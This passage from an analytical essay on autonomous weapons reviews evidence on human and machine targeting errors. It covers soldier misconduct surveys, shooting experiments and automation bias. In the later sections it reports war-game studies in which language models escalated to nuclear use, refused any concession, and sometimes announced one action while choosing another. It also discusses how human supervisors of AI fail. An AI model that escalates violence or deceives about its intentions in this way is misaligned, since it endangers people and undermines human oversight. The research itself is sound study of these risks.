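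The historian Roger Spiller examined how Marshall got the 15 per cent figure in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988). Marshall held group interviews with soldiers soon after battles, but Spiller found no tally in his surviving notebooks of who had fired. John Westover, an officer who accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews, could not remember him asking. Spiller concluded that Marshall had probably invented the systematic data behind the ratio. The figure may still reflect an experienced observer's impression that many men didn't shoot, but the fallibility argument shouldn't rely on it as a measurement.

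Arkin also cites a study of the Korean War in which half the pilots of F-86 fighters never fired their guns. A fighter pilot can fly many missions without getting an enemy aircraft in range, so the figure may reflect a lack of targets more than an unwillingness to fire.

Even if Marshall was right, his finding may not help Arkin, who concludes from such figures that soldiers lacked an "offensive spirit". A rifleman who doesn't fire fails a commander who needs a hill taken, but he doesn't break the law of war, which limits whom he may shoot and doesn't oblige him to shoot anyone. If ordinary men are deeply reluctant to kill, as Marshall thought, that reluctance may also protect a farmer who walks into view at the wrong moment, and a weapon that fired whenever its rules allowed would not have it.

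Not firing can also lead to civilian deaths. A soldier who freezes while gunmen attack a village has failed the people he was there to protect, whether fear or conscience stopped him. A count of men who fired doesn't show whether the others froze or held back because they weren't sure of their targets. Arkin intends his robot to hold its fire when it is uncertain, so he can't treat every soldier who didn't fire as an example of human failing.

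In the Vietnam study that Arkin cites, all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. This steep rise with combat is consistent with the Iraq surveys. Arkin calls the numbers staggering, but they include witnesses as well as murderers. If two men in a platoon of thirty killed a prisoner in front of the rest, all thirty would be counted. The study as Arkin reports it therefore doesn't show how many soldiers killed unlawfully.

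### Ethics training in the middle of a tour

Warner and colleagues also studied whether training could reduce misconduct. After the 2007 survey showed no improvement, the general commanding the American-led division in central Iraq ordered a training programme for everyone under him. A team that was led by the division's psychiatrist and included a lawyer and a chaplain designed a 60-to-90-minute session around short clips from war films. One clip, from *Platoon*, showed soldiers searching a village just after a fight, after which the trainees discussed stress and excessive force. Senior officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until the training had reached every soldier.

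The researchers followed one infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers on a fifteen-month tour. For the pre-training comparison, they used the answers 397 of its soldiers gave to the 2007 survey three to four months into the tour. The brigade held the training between December 2007 and January 2008. About three months later, the researchers invited 500 randomly chosen soldiers to fill in an anonymous questionnaire with the same ethics questions, and 421 did so.

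The table gives the percentages that Warner and colleagues report for soldiers in the two surveys across Iraq and for the brigade.

| Answer | Iraq 2006 | Iraq 2007 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 37 | 34 | 30 | 21 |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
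| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36 | 34 | 36 | 59 |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent | 44 | 41 | 42 | 64 |

The fall in damage to property is far too large to be due to chance. So few soldiers admitted to hitting and kicking at either time that the fall there might be due to chance. The share who had witnessed a comrade brutalise or mistreat a noncombatant dropped from 8.6 to 2.9 per cent, and support for torture to save a soldier's life fell from 39 to 27 per cent.

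The brigade had no untrained comparison group, so something other than the training could have caused the change. Warner and colleagues reply that conduct should have got worse, since the soldiers in the second sample had seen more combat. For example, 26 per cent of them had fired a weapon, compared with 19 per cent of the first sample. They also report that, in the 2007 survey, unethical behaviour was more common among soldiers who had been in Iraq longer. But according to the Surgeon General's report on that survey, unethical behaviour declined in the last four months of a deployment. The brigade's second questionnaire was given near the start of that period, so some of the improvement might have happened without the training.

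Commanders had also recently told the soldiers which answers were right. Anonymity makes it easier for soldiers to admit to kicking someone, but it doesn't stop them from repeating what they have just been taught. This is a particular problem for the questions about reporting comrades, which ask what a soldier would do, not what he has done. The drop in mistreatment that soldiers reported witnessing is somewhat stronger evidence, because a witness has less to hide.

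Even with these doubts, the results support Sharkey's recommendation to spend the money on better training, and they weaken Arkin's claim that many soldiers can't follow the law. They don't refute Heller, who doubts that training can correct snap judgements under fire. A soldier usually has time to think before he wrecks a house, but he may have none when a car speeds towards his checkpoint. Warner and colleagues didn't measure what soldiers do in that situation.

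A later trial had a stronger design but measured soldiers' anger at home rather than their conduct in war. *The Effects of Platoon Leader Mental Health and Resilience Training* describes this randomised trial, which involved 99 platoon leaders and 276 soldiers at a base in the United States. Three months after the leaders' training, their soldiers reported less anger than soldiers in the comparison group, but the difference was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The result suggests that the anger Arkin wants to remove from lethal force decisions depends partly on how officers lead.

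The services expanded their own training after the 2006 survey. The Marine Corps raised the time recruits spend on its core values from 14 hours to 41.5. The Department of Defense nevertheless told Congress that no training could cover every scenario or completely prevent violations. More than a third of the trained soldiers in Iraq still did not agree that they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

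### From survey answers to a comparison with machines

All the Iraq figures come from soldiers' own reports, and some soldiers will have hidden what they did. The question also covered only violence "when it was not necessary", so a soldier who thought all his violence was justified could truthfully answer "never". The true rate of mistreatment may therefore be higher than 10 per cent, though nobody can say by how much.

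The figures also come from a war in which fighters hid among civilians, which the Department of Defense said made it harder to tell them apart. Arkin would keep his robots out of counterinsurgencies like this, so his main evidence of human failure comes from the kind of war he would leave to humans. Soldiers might behave better in wars between states, where he wants to use the robots.

The surveys include no data on machines. They count soldiers who did a given thing at least once over weeks or months, so a man who kicked one detainee counts the same as a man who kicked one every day. They therefore don't measure how often soldiers make wrong decisions, so that rate can't be compared with a machine's.

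## Experiments on human decisions to shoot

In an experiment, the researcher knows which targets are armed and so can count wrong decisions to shoot, which wasn't possible in the surveys of soldiers. The best-known experiments use a simple video game about police work.

### Race and the threshold for shooting

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues showed 40 students at the University of Colorado a series of photographs of parks, stations and pavements, until a young man appeared in one of them. He was Black or white, and he held either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. The student had 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot", and played 80 rounds. Mistakes were rare, at about 4 per cent, but on average students shot an armed man 10 milliseconds sooner if he was Black, and took 11 milliseconds longer to decide against shooting an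 unarmed man if he was Black.

A difference of ten milliseconds is unlikely to decide whether someone lives or dies. In a second experiment, with 39 students, the researchers cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds, and the bias appeared in the students' errors instead of their speed. The students shot about 16 per cent of the unarmed Black men and 12 per cent of the unarmed white men. They failed to shoot 7 per cent of the armed Black men and 12 per cent of the armed white men. These figures exclude six pictures that misled unusually many students, including one of a man with a stripe on his shorts that looked like a gun. With those six included, the difference between the error rates for unarmed Black and unarmed white men is no longer statistically significant.

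To separate seeing from deciding, the researchers used signal detection theory. It assumes that people place each target somewhere on a scale of apparent threat and shoot if he is above a certain threshold. Let H be the share of armed men a person shoots and F the share of unarmed men he shoots. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then:

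d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells armed men from unarmed ones. The threshold, c, is zero if the person favours neither answer and negative if the person leans towards shooting. The students' sensitivity was almost identical for Black and white targets (2.48 and 2.47), but their threshold was −0.24 for Black targets and 0.03 for white ones. That gap is nearly as large as the standard deviation between students, about 0.3.

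Heller stresses this finding. The students distinguished guns from phones equally well whatever the race of the man holding them, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. The participants were students and, in a fourth experiment, members of the public, not police officers as Heller says. Black and white participants in the fourth experiment were equally biased. In the third experiment, students showed more bias the more they thought American culture stereotypes Black people as violent, but their bias didn't vary with their own prejudice. An army therefore couldn't remove the bias just by rejecting prejudiced recruits.

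Heller's reading claims slightly more than the numbers support. If skin colour made every Black man look a little more threatening, students with one fixed threshold would shoot more Black men, both armed and unarmed, and the formulas would still show the same d′ and a lower c. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* favours an explanation like this, in which race affects how people build up evidence before they decide. There is also some evidence that race affects sensitivity. *Pulling away from the trigger* cites work by Greenwald and colleagues in which people had more trouble telling weapons from harmless objects when the target was Black.

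The first premise of the fallibility argument holds whichever explanation is right, because an unarmed man dies either way. The difference matters for correcting the fault, because telling soldiers to be more certain before they fire may not be enough if race has already distorted how certain they feel.

### Police officers against civilians

Five years later, in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, the same group (Correll, Park and colleagues) compared 124 police officers from Denver, 113 officers from fourteen states and 127 Denver civilians. They then repeated the experiment under the shorter time limit with 31 other Denver officers and 45 civilians.

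| Group | Time limit (ms) | Sensitivity, Black / white targets | Threshold, Black / white targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, national | 850 | 3.42 / 3.43 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Officers, Denver | 850 | 3.54 / 3.50 | −0.03 / 0.01 |
| Civilians, Denver | 850 | 3.12 / 3.24 | −0.09 / −0.03 |
| Officers, Denver | 630 | 2.39 / 2.17 | −0.07 / −0.12 |
| Civilians, Denver | 630 | 1.39 / 1.47 | −0.30 / −0.19 |

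The officers were clearly better than the civilians at telling armed men from unarmed ones. Civilians set a lower threshold for shooting Black targets under both time limits, whereas officers showed little or no such bias. The evidence for this difference in bias is weaker, because it fell just short of statistical significance between officers and civilians under the short limit and well short across the three groups under the long one. The officers' reaction times were as biased as the civilians'. Officers took longer to decide against shooting an unarmed Black man than an unarmed white one, but they usually reached the right decision.

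Training is the obvious explanation, though police forces may also attract or select people who are good at such tasks. Among the officers from around the country, those who had practised more building searches against live actors were somewhat better at spotting weapons (r = 0.20). Time in classrooms, on firing ranges and in front of video simulators made no measurable difference.

When participants had 220 milliseconds less to decide, their share of wrong answers rose from 4.7 to 16 per cent. This is good evidence for the first premise's claim about haste, but it also suggests a remedy that requires no machine. A commander can give a sentry several extra seconds by moving a checkpoint's barrier further down the road.

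A third experiment tested whether practice alone would help. Fifty-eight students played the game twice on one day and twice more two days later. The difference in threshold disappeared in the second game on each day, but it had come back by the start of the second day. The effect of fifteen minutes of practice evidently wears off within 48 hours. Denver's recruits get about 72 hours of weapons training and have to requalify every three months.

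### Cadets, clothing and first impressions

In a study closer to the circumstances of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Fleming, Bandy and Kimble tested 37 male cadets at Norwich University, an American military college. Each cadet saw a man's face, then a brief image of a gun or a tool, and had to decide at once whether to shoot. After a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing, cadets reacted to guns faster and more accurately, but they also shot more often when the object was a tool. Like the Colorado students, they became readier to shoot whether or not it was the right decision.

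The sample is small and comes from one college, and the man pictured wasn't holding the object. The experiment shows that a face and a turban can prime a cadet to see a threat, but it doesn't show how he would judge a man standing in front of him holding a drill.

*Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* reports a more recent and much larger test of about 440 police officers and civilians, using Arab and white targets who held the objects themselves. Participants made fewer mistakes with armed Arab men than with armed white men and responded to them faster, but the differences were small, about a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. These results support the idea that people associate Arabs with weapons, though failing to notice a white man's weapon is a different error from shooting an Arab man who is holding a harmless object such as a drill.

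Carrying a rifle may also make a soldier more likely to think that other people are armed. Heller cites experiments in which students who held a gun were more likely than students who held a ball to report that a man in a picture was armed. *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* describes a randomised trial and supports the same conclusion. Retraining can't easily remove the cause, because soldiers in combat have to carry weapons.

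Heller also describes an experiment on something close to scenario fulfilment. Operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system watched aircraft cross a screen one at a time and decided whether to attack. Some aircraft showed signs of being friendly at one moment and hostile at another. The earlier a misleading sign appeared, the more likely the operators were to rely on it, and accurate signs that came later often failed to change their minds. This is among the best evidence for the first premise, because the participants were trained and their real job also consists of watching a screen.

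### Sleep loss and stress

The evidence on fatigue from soldiers and cadets is fairly consistent. *Integrating the Human into the Total System* (2013) reports that sleep deprivation harmed target identification and complex decisions in both experienced soldiers and cadets. In *When Fatigue Turns Deadly*, Ma, Correll and colleagues (2013) link fatigue to greater racial bias in decisions to shoot. They suggest that overriding a stereotype takes mental effort, and that tired people are less able to make that effort. If so, a tired officer would resemble the civilians in Denver.

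Researchers at the University of Texas studied a kind of rapid, intuitive sorting in 49 US military cadets, according to ABC News' *When Sleep Suffers, So Does Decisiveness*. UT News' *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (2009) reports that moderate sleep loss made some people give up a faster and more accurate way of deciding. This complicates Heller's contrast between error-prone intuition and reliable deliberation, because the better method, which tired cadets were liable to lose, was the intuitive one.

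Tiredness also affects decisions that allow more time. Olsen, Pallesen and Eid, in *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, gave 71 Norwegian officer cadets five moral dilemmas, once when rested and once after a long period of too little sleep. They varied the order so that practice couldn't explain the result. Lack of sleep severely impaired the cadets' ability to reason from principles. The result is relevant to a lawyer or official who has to judge at the end of a long week whether a strike would be proportionate, although the cadets weren't deciding whether to shoot anyone. Armies can reduce this problem with shifts and rest, at least for office staff.

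The evidence on fear is less helpful to the argument. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel made shoot-or-don't-shoot decisions, sometimes under threat of an electric shock. Under threat, they decided sooner and with less confidence, but were no worse at telling friend from foe. Unclear images did make them worse at this. When they were less sure what they were seeing, they leaned towards shooting, so they hit more enemies but also more of their own side.

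A threatened shock is much milder than a threat to one's life, so the result doesn't show that frightened soldiers shoot accurately. Researchers can't ethically make participants believe they are about to die, or cause a loss, such as a friend's death, that might make them want revenge. Fear and anger are central to Arkin's case, but experimenters can reproduce them only in a weak form. They can study fatigue much more realistically by keeping people awake.

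### Training people to hold fire

Some people shoot a civilian because they have already begun to fire and can't stop in time. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, tested whether training could improve the ability to stop, which psychologists call response inhibition. According to Labroots' *Training can keep cops from trigger errors*, 88 young adults played a shooting game on a Nintendo Wii. Participants shot more civilians if they were worse at cancelling a response they had already started. Motor impulsivity, a tendency to act hastily that the researchers measured separately, made no difference.

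*Itchy Trigger Finger?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that some of the participants then did three one-hour sessions of inhibition exercises, while others practised searching for objects in pictures. The first group then shot fewer civilians and the second didn't improve, so the gain is unlikely to have come from extra attention or from playing the game again. The association's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training* reports that people with more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) improved most.

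*The neuroscience of (not) pulling the trigger* (theGIST, 2015) reports that the participants spared more civilians and also hit more of the right targets, so they weren't just shooting less. In signal detection theory, this is an improvement in sensitivity. It is more valuable than a higher threshold for shooting, which would spare civilians but leave more armed enemies standing.

Heller doubts that training can correct snap judgements under fire, and this experiment is evidence, though not decisive, against the broadest form of that doubt. Duke Today (2015) reports that when the results came out, the researchers did not yet know how long the benefit would last. The students who practised the police game had lost their benefit in two days. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues point out in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* that earlier studies of such training used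 untrained people, simulated weapons or both.

*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of fifteen eye-tracking studies, describes elite officers who increasingly fixed their gaze on an armed suspect's hand before correctly shooting him. The share of their glances that fell on the object he held rose from 18 to 71 per cent. The review links precise attention to correct decisions both to shoot and to hold fire. Instructors could teach officers to watch a suspect's hands, but comparing elite officers with others can't prove that this habit makes them accurate.

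### From the laboratory to combat

The percentages in these experiments don't predict how many civilians soldiers will shoot. In the Colorado game, half of all targets were armed, a far higher share than on most streets. The scoring also favoured shooting. Players won 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, and lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one, so the best strategy was to shoot anyone more than one-third likely to have a gun. The law of war, by contrast, requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

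The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to combat. If a turban, a rifle in the hand or a night without sleep pushes people towards error in several different tasks, it probably does so in combat too. The size of the effect in combat is uncertain, and laboratory tests may understate it. Psychologists at Washington State University noted that sleep loss had only small effects on decisions in earlier laboratory tests but large ones outside the laboratory, according to WSU News' *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*.

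People also make serious mistakes in more realistic tests that use live actors instead of photographs. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* describes a test in which 24 people carrying non-lethal training ammunition confronted actors. All of them shot the armed attacker, but six also shot an unarmed man who behaved aggressively, and two shot an unarmed man who was passive, although both unarmed actors had instructions to obey every command. One participant shot both unarmed men, so seven of the 24 shot at least one. The group is too small to give a reliable rate, and the researchers ran this test before the participants received the training under study.

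The video games resemble only some decisions in war. A sentry with a car speeding towards him may have about as little time as the players did. A drone crew can often watch a man for an hour, and an analyst may study him for weeks, so what people do in 630 milliseconds is weak evidence of how either would decide. The Patriot and moral-reasoning experiments are more relevant to them, because first impressions and fatigue can affect people who have time to think.

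Players of the video games also decide alone, whereas a soldier usually has comrades, a sergeant and rules of engagement. Such rules work partly by changing how much evidence a soldier needs before he fires. An order not to fire unless fired upon, for example, protects unarmed people by making him wait for stronger evidence, at some risk to himself. The games had no such orders, so they can't show how much of the bias would remain if players had to follow them.

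Comrades don't always help, however. In another experiment, severely stressed and sleep-deprived military students, all lieutenants, were ordered to fire at dummies in what they believed was a live-ammunition exercise, but the targets turned out to be people. Fifty-nine per cent fired. The others all said they had held their fire because they noticed people in the target area, but only one of them tried to warn the rest. Every student was exhausted, so the experiment can't show how many rested lieutenants would have fired or stayed silent. But an army can teach soldiers that anyone who sees a civilian in the line of fire must shout to the others to stop.

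## Experiments on machine decisions and on people who rely on machines

Machines don't lose sleep or want revenge, so premise 2 holds for those faults, but machines may have others. The evidence on this comes mainly from vision software, which recognises people and objects, and from language models, which researchers have tested as advisers or leaders in imaginary crises.

### Recognising people and what they do

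Vision software learns patterns from large numbers of labelled pictures, and it can fail when the light, weather or camera angle differs from those in the pictures. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) use this weakness to argue against Heller. They cite a 2020 review of software that recognises human actions, which lists differences between people, poor image quality, changes of viewpoint and bad weather among the unsolved problems. They also cite researchers who find violence especially hard to detect, because there are too few recordings to learn from and violent acts can look very different from one another or much like harmless ones.

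This is a problem for Heller's account of distinction, which relies on what people wear and do. A uniform is an object, but surrendering and marking a target for attack are actions, which a weapon would have to recognise from moving images. Schwarz and Renic also quote Paddy Walker, who writes on autonomous weapons, warning that even slightly unfamiliar data will confuse a weapon's software, particularly when the enemy is hidden or camouflaged. Enemies who know this will try to exploit it by changing their appearance.

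Schwarz and Renic are committed opponents of autonomous weapons, but they accept that more data and better hardware will probably solve some of the problems. Their evidence doesn't include a count of battlefield errors, but it is another reason not to rely on the vendors' figures that Heller quotes.

### A crisis over Taiwan

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same war game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The players advised the American president during a stand-off between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first recommended a response and set rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused casualties on the Chinese boats, and they had to plan for China's reaction. Each model played 80 games in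 every set-up the researchers tried. In the main comparison, each model wrote a discussion between six imaginary experts before giving their decision.

Players could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates not statistically different from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. However, with only 48 human teams, the study could have missed sizeable differences. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automatic targeting.

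Some of the models' behaviour would be strange in a person. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the briefing included three priorities from the president, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to any model's choices. The imaginary experts also rarely disagreed, even when their instructions stressed that they had to discuss the options. This looks like an extreme form of groupthink, one of the faults that Heller finds in soldiers.

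The researchers told some teams of human experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it wasn't, but found no effect on what the teams recommended. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The result matters for Heller's proposal to replace control with certification because the teams were doing part of a certification board's job, and a board that ignored a weapon's accuracy would provide no protection.

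### Nuclear crises

The models in that study are now old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

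At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how far each model escalated, as a percentage of the games it played.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
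| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme nuclear choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time the model had to work out its move, so haste doesn't explain the difference as it might for a soldier. A player who is about to lose for good may have good reason to gamble. Payne also points out that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Testers of such systems can't assume that a model that seems restrained in one scenario will be restrained in another.

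The models' forecasts are a bigger problem for Arkin, who thinks robots need not suffer from scenario fulfilment. In one game, Claude was well ahead on the eleventh of twelve turns. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following it up, and Claude wrote in its assessment that this was a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. In another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of saying one thing and doing another, and forecast a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear one. In both cases, a model made the mistake of fitting what it saw to what it already expected, and fear was not the cause.

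These are individual examples that Payne selected. Language models learn from human writing and may pick up human habits of thought. The ethical governor follows coded rules, so it doesn't have this source of error. But a designer who builds a weapon around a language model can't assume that the weapon will avoid scenario fulfilment just because it has no fear.

Payne had no human players, so his study can't show whether people would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules. He calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". Neither his game nor the Taiwan one tests a decision to attack a particular target. No player had to tell a fighter from a farmer, notice that a man had surrendered, or estimate how many people were inside a house. The players' task was closer to that of officials who advise on whether to use force, and the results give little reason to expect an adviser without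 fear to be cautious.

### Automation bias

Many proposals for military AI keep a person in charge of the final decision. The person is a useful safeguard only if he notices when the machine is wrong, and automation bias makes this less likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of this bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a vehicle that the software has labelled a missile launcher when the video shows a water tanker. In an error of omission, he fails to act because the machine gave no warning, for example by not checking a road for civilians because the software hasn't flagged any.

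People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, where they say the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. If so, the disaster that Arkin attributes to scenario fulfilment also involved algorithm aversion.

Improving an autonomous weapon could weaken the human check on it, because better machines may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen the software get a thousand targets right has little reason to check the next one carefully.

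### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice from a machine. Participants played a drone operator in a simulation and were reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

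The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that it agreed or disagreed at random. The participants never learnt whether they or the robot had been right. In the first experiment, 135 people changed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their accuracy was 72 per cent before the robot's advice, and fell to 54 per cent in the rounds where it disagreed. In an online experiment, 423 people changed 67 per cent of the answers that the robot disputed, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

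The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid standing in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. In the second, participants deferred 65 per cent of the time to a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box. They rated the robots as better at the task than themselves, and they were more likely to defer when they were less confident in their first answer.

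Giving way was partly reasonable, because the pictures had gone by quickly and someone who is unsure what he saw has good reason to listen to a partner that seems competent. Worryingly, though, people didn't discover that the partner was useless, even though it contradicted half their answers. An officer who approves strikes may be in a similar position, because he may not find out until much later, if at all, who was in the building.

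Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble real military target identification, and they recommend repeating the work with military participants. They didn't compare the machine with a human adviser, so their results don't show that people trust machines more than they would trust a colleague.

### Soldiers, the public and human advisers

A field study by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), *Robots in the moral loop*, compared robot advisers with human ones. Sixty-two American military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control exercise, 41 with a robot and the rest with a person. In an imaginary war, the cadets then had to choose between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians, with five options ranging from one extreme to the other. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About 49 per cent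 of the cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did about 48 per cent of those with a human adviser.

The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians at the cost of more soldiers' lives. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer. Only the recommendation had changed, not the facts, which is uncomfortable evidence about the people who might have to judge proportionality. But the groups were small, and no group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The study suggests that what looks like automation bias may partly be a general readiness to follow advice.

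People's knowledge of AI also affects how much they rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants identified aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course for supervisors could make them trust the software more than they should.

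Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that military personnel would do the task differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues later tested this by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging how far to trust the algorithm. This may be because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, although Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did were students earning a small course bonus, not officers approving strikes in a war. Still, the result suggests that armies could reduce automation bias by training supervisors or selecting the right ones.

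### What weak supervision implies

Defenders of autonomous weapons can use these experiments to support Heller's case for removing the supervisor. If the supervisor approves nearly everything, he adds delay but no protection. He may also give commanders a false sense of security, since they can cite a human check that doesn't work.

Critics say the machine causes the poor judgement. Schwarz and Renic argue that AI targeting turns signing off on targets into a mechanical task. They quote a press report that people using Project Maven, an American targeting programme, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If an army compares an officer's judgement under these conditions with the machine's, it is measuring judgement that the machine helped to impair. A fair comparison would use an officer who had the time and information to examine the target himself.

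Holbrook and colleagues' figures support the critics, at least when the machine performs badly. The table shows how often people and the robot identified the target correctly. The middle row is an estimate for all rounds, combining those where the robot agreed and those where it disagreed.

| Who decided | First experiment (%) | Second experiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 72 | 65 |
| Person with the robot's advice | 63 | 53 |
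| Robot alone | 50 | 50 |

Removing the supervisor would have made the results worse, and removing the robot would have made them better. But no army would knowingly buy a weapon that identified targets at random, so it matters how the comparison changes as the machine improves. Let p be the person's accuracy alone and q the machine's, and assume that each makes mistakes independently of the other. When the machine disagrees, the person drops a share a of his right answers and a share b of his wrong ones. Together they are then right with probability

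p − p(1 − q)a + (1 − p)qb

The second term is the accuracy they lose when the person abandons a right answer for the machine's wrong one, and the third is what they gain when he abandons a wrong answer for the machine's right one. If a and b are equal, the person defers to the machine equally often whether he is right or wrong, and the result always lies between p and q. Supervision is then never better than leaving the decision to whichever of the two is more accurate. Together they can be more accurate than either alone only if the person defers more often when he is wrong than when he is right.

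The percentages from the first experiment imply that people dropped about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. If they behaved the same way with a better machine, the pair would beat both the person alone and the machine alone if the machine's accuracy was between about two-thirds and four-fifths. Above that range, the machine would do better alone. The second experiment's percentages imply that people dropped right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, in which case the pair would never beat both. The article's own statistical model found the opposite, so the published figures don't settle whether people can supervise machines usefully.

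Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although killing a civilian is worse than letting a fighter go. In both experiments, participants were more reluctant to change their answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the other way round. Suppose a supervisor can cancel an attack but can't order one. Even if he resists the machine only a third of the time when he thinks it is wrong, he will prevent some unlawful killings. He will also cancel some lawful attacks, and the enemy fighters he spares may kill soldiers or civilians. So the weakness of supervision does not by itself show that an army should remove it.

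### An experiment that would separate the two readings

None of these studies compares officers working alone, a capable machine working alone and officers supervising that machine on the same targets. An experiment that did so could test both readings. It would need trained officers, recordings of real or staged scenes in which the researchers know who is a fighter, and some scenes with weather, clothing or camera angles that the machine's training didn't cover. The researchers would randomly assign the officers to four groups and run the machine alone on the same scenes:

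- officers who decide alone, with as much time as they would normally have to study a target
- officers who decide alone at the speed the machine would set
- officers who see the machine's recommendation first and approve or reject it at that speed
- officers who examine the scene and record their own judgement, with reasons, before they see the recommendation.

The results would support the defenders' reading if the machine alone killed fewer civilians than the officers who had plenty of time, and if supervision didn't reduce the number further. They would support the critics' reading if those officers did at least as well as the machine, while the officers who supervised it did worse. Comparing the two groups who decide alone would show how much of the damage comes from speed, and comparing the second group with the third would show how much comes from the machine's advice.

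The fourth group tests a possible remedy. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive advice, or showing advice only when they ask for it. Their own participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed, so recording a first answer is not enough. Having to examine the evidence and write down reasons might work better.

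The machine's mistakes would have to be about as rare as in service, because supervisors check less carefully when the machine is nearly always right. The experiment would therefore have to run for weeks. At the end, the researchers should test the supervisors again without the machine. If the supervisors had become worse at judging targets on their own, the critics would have evidence of lasting damage.

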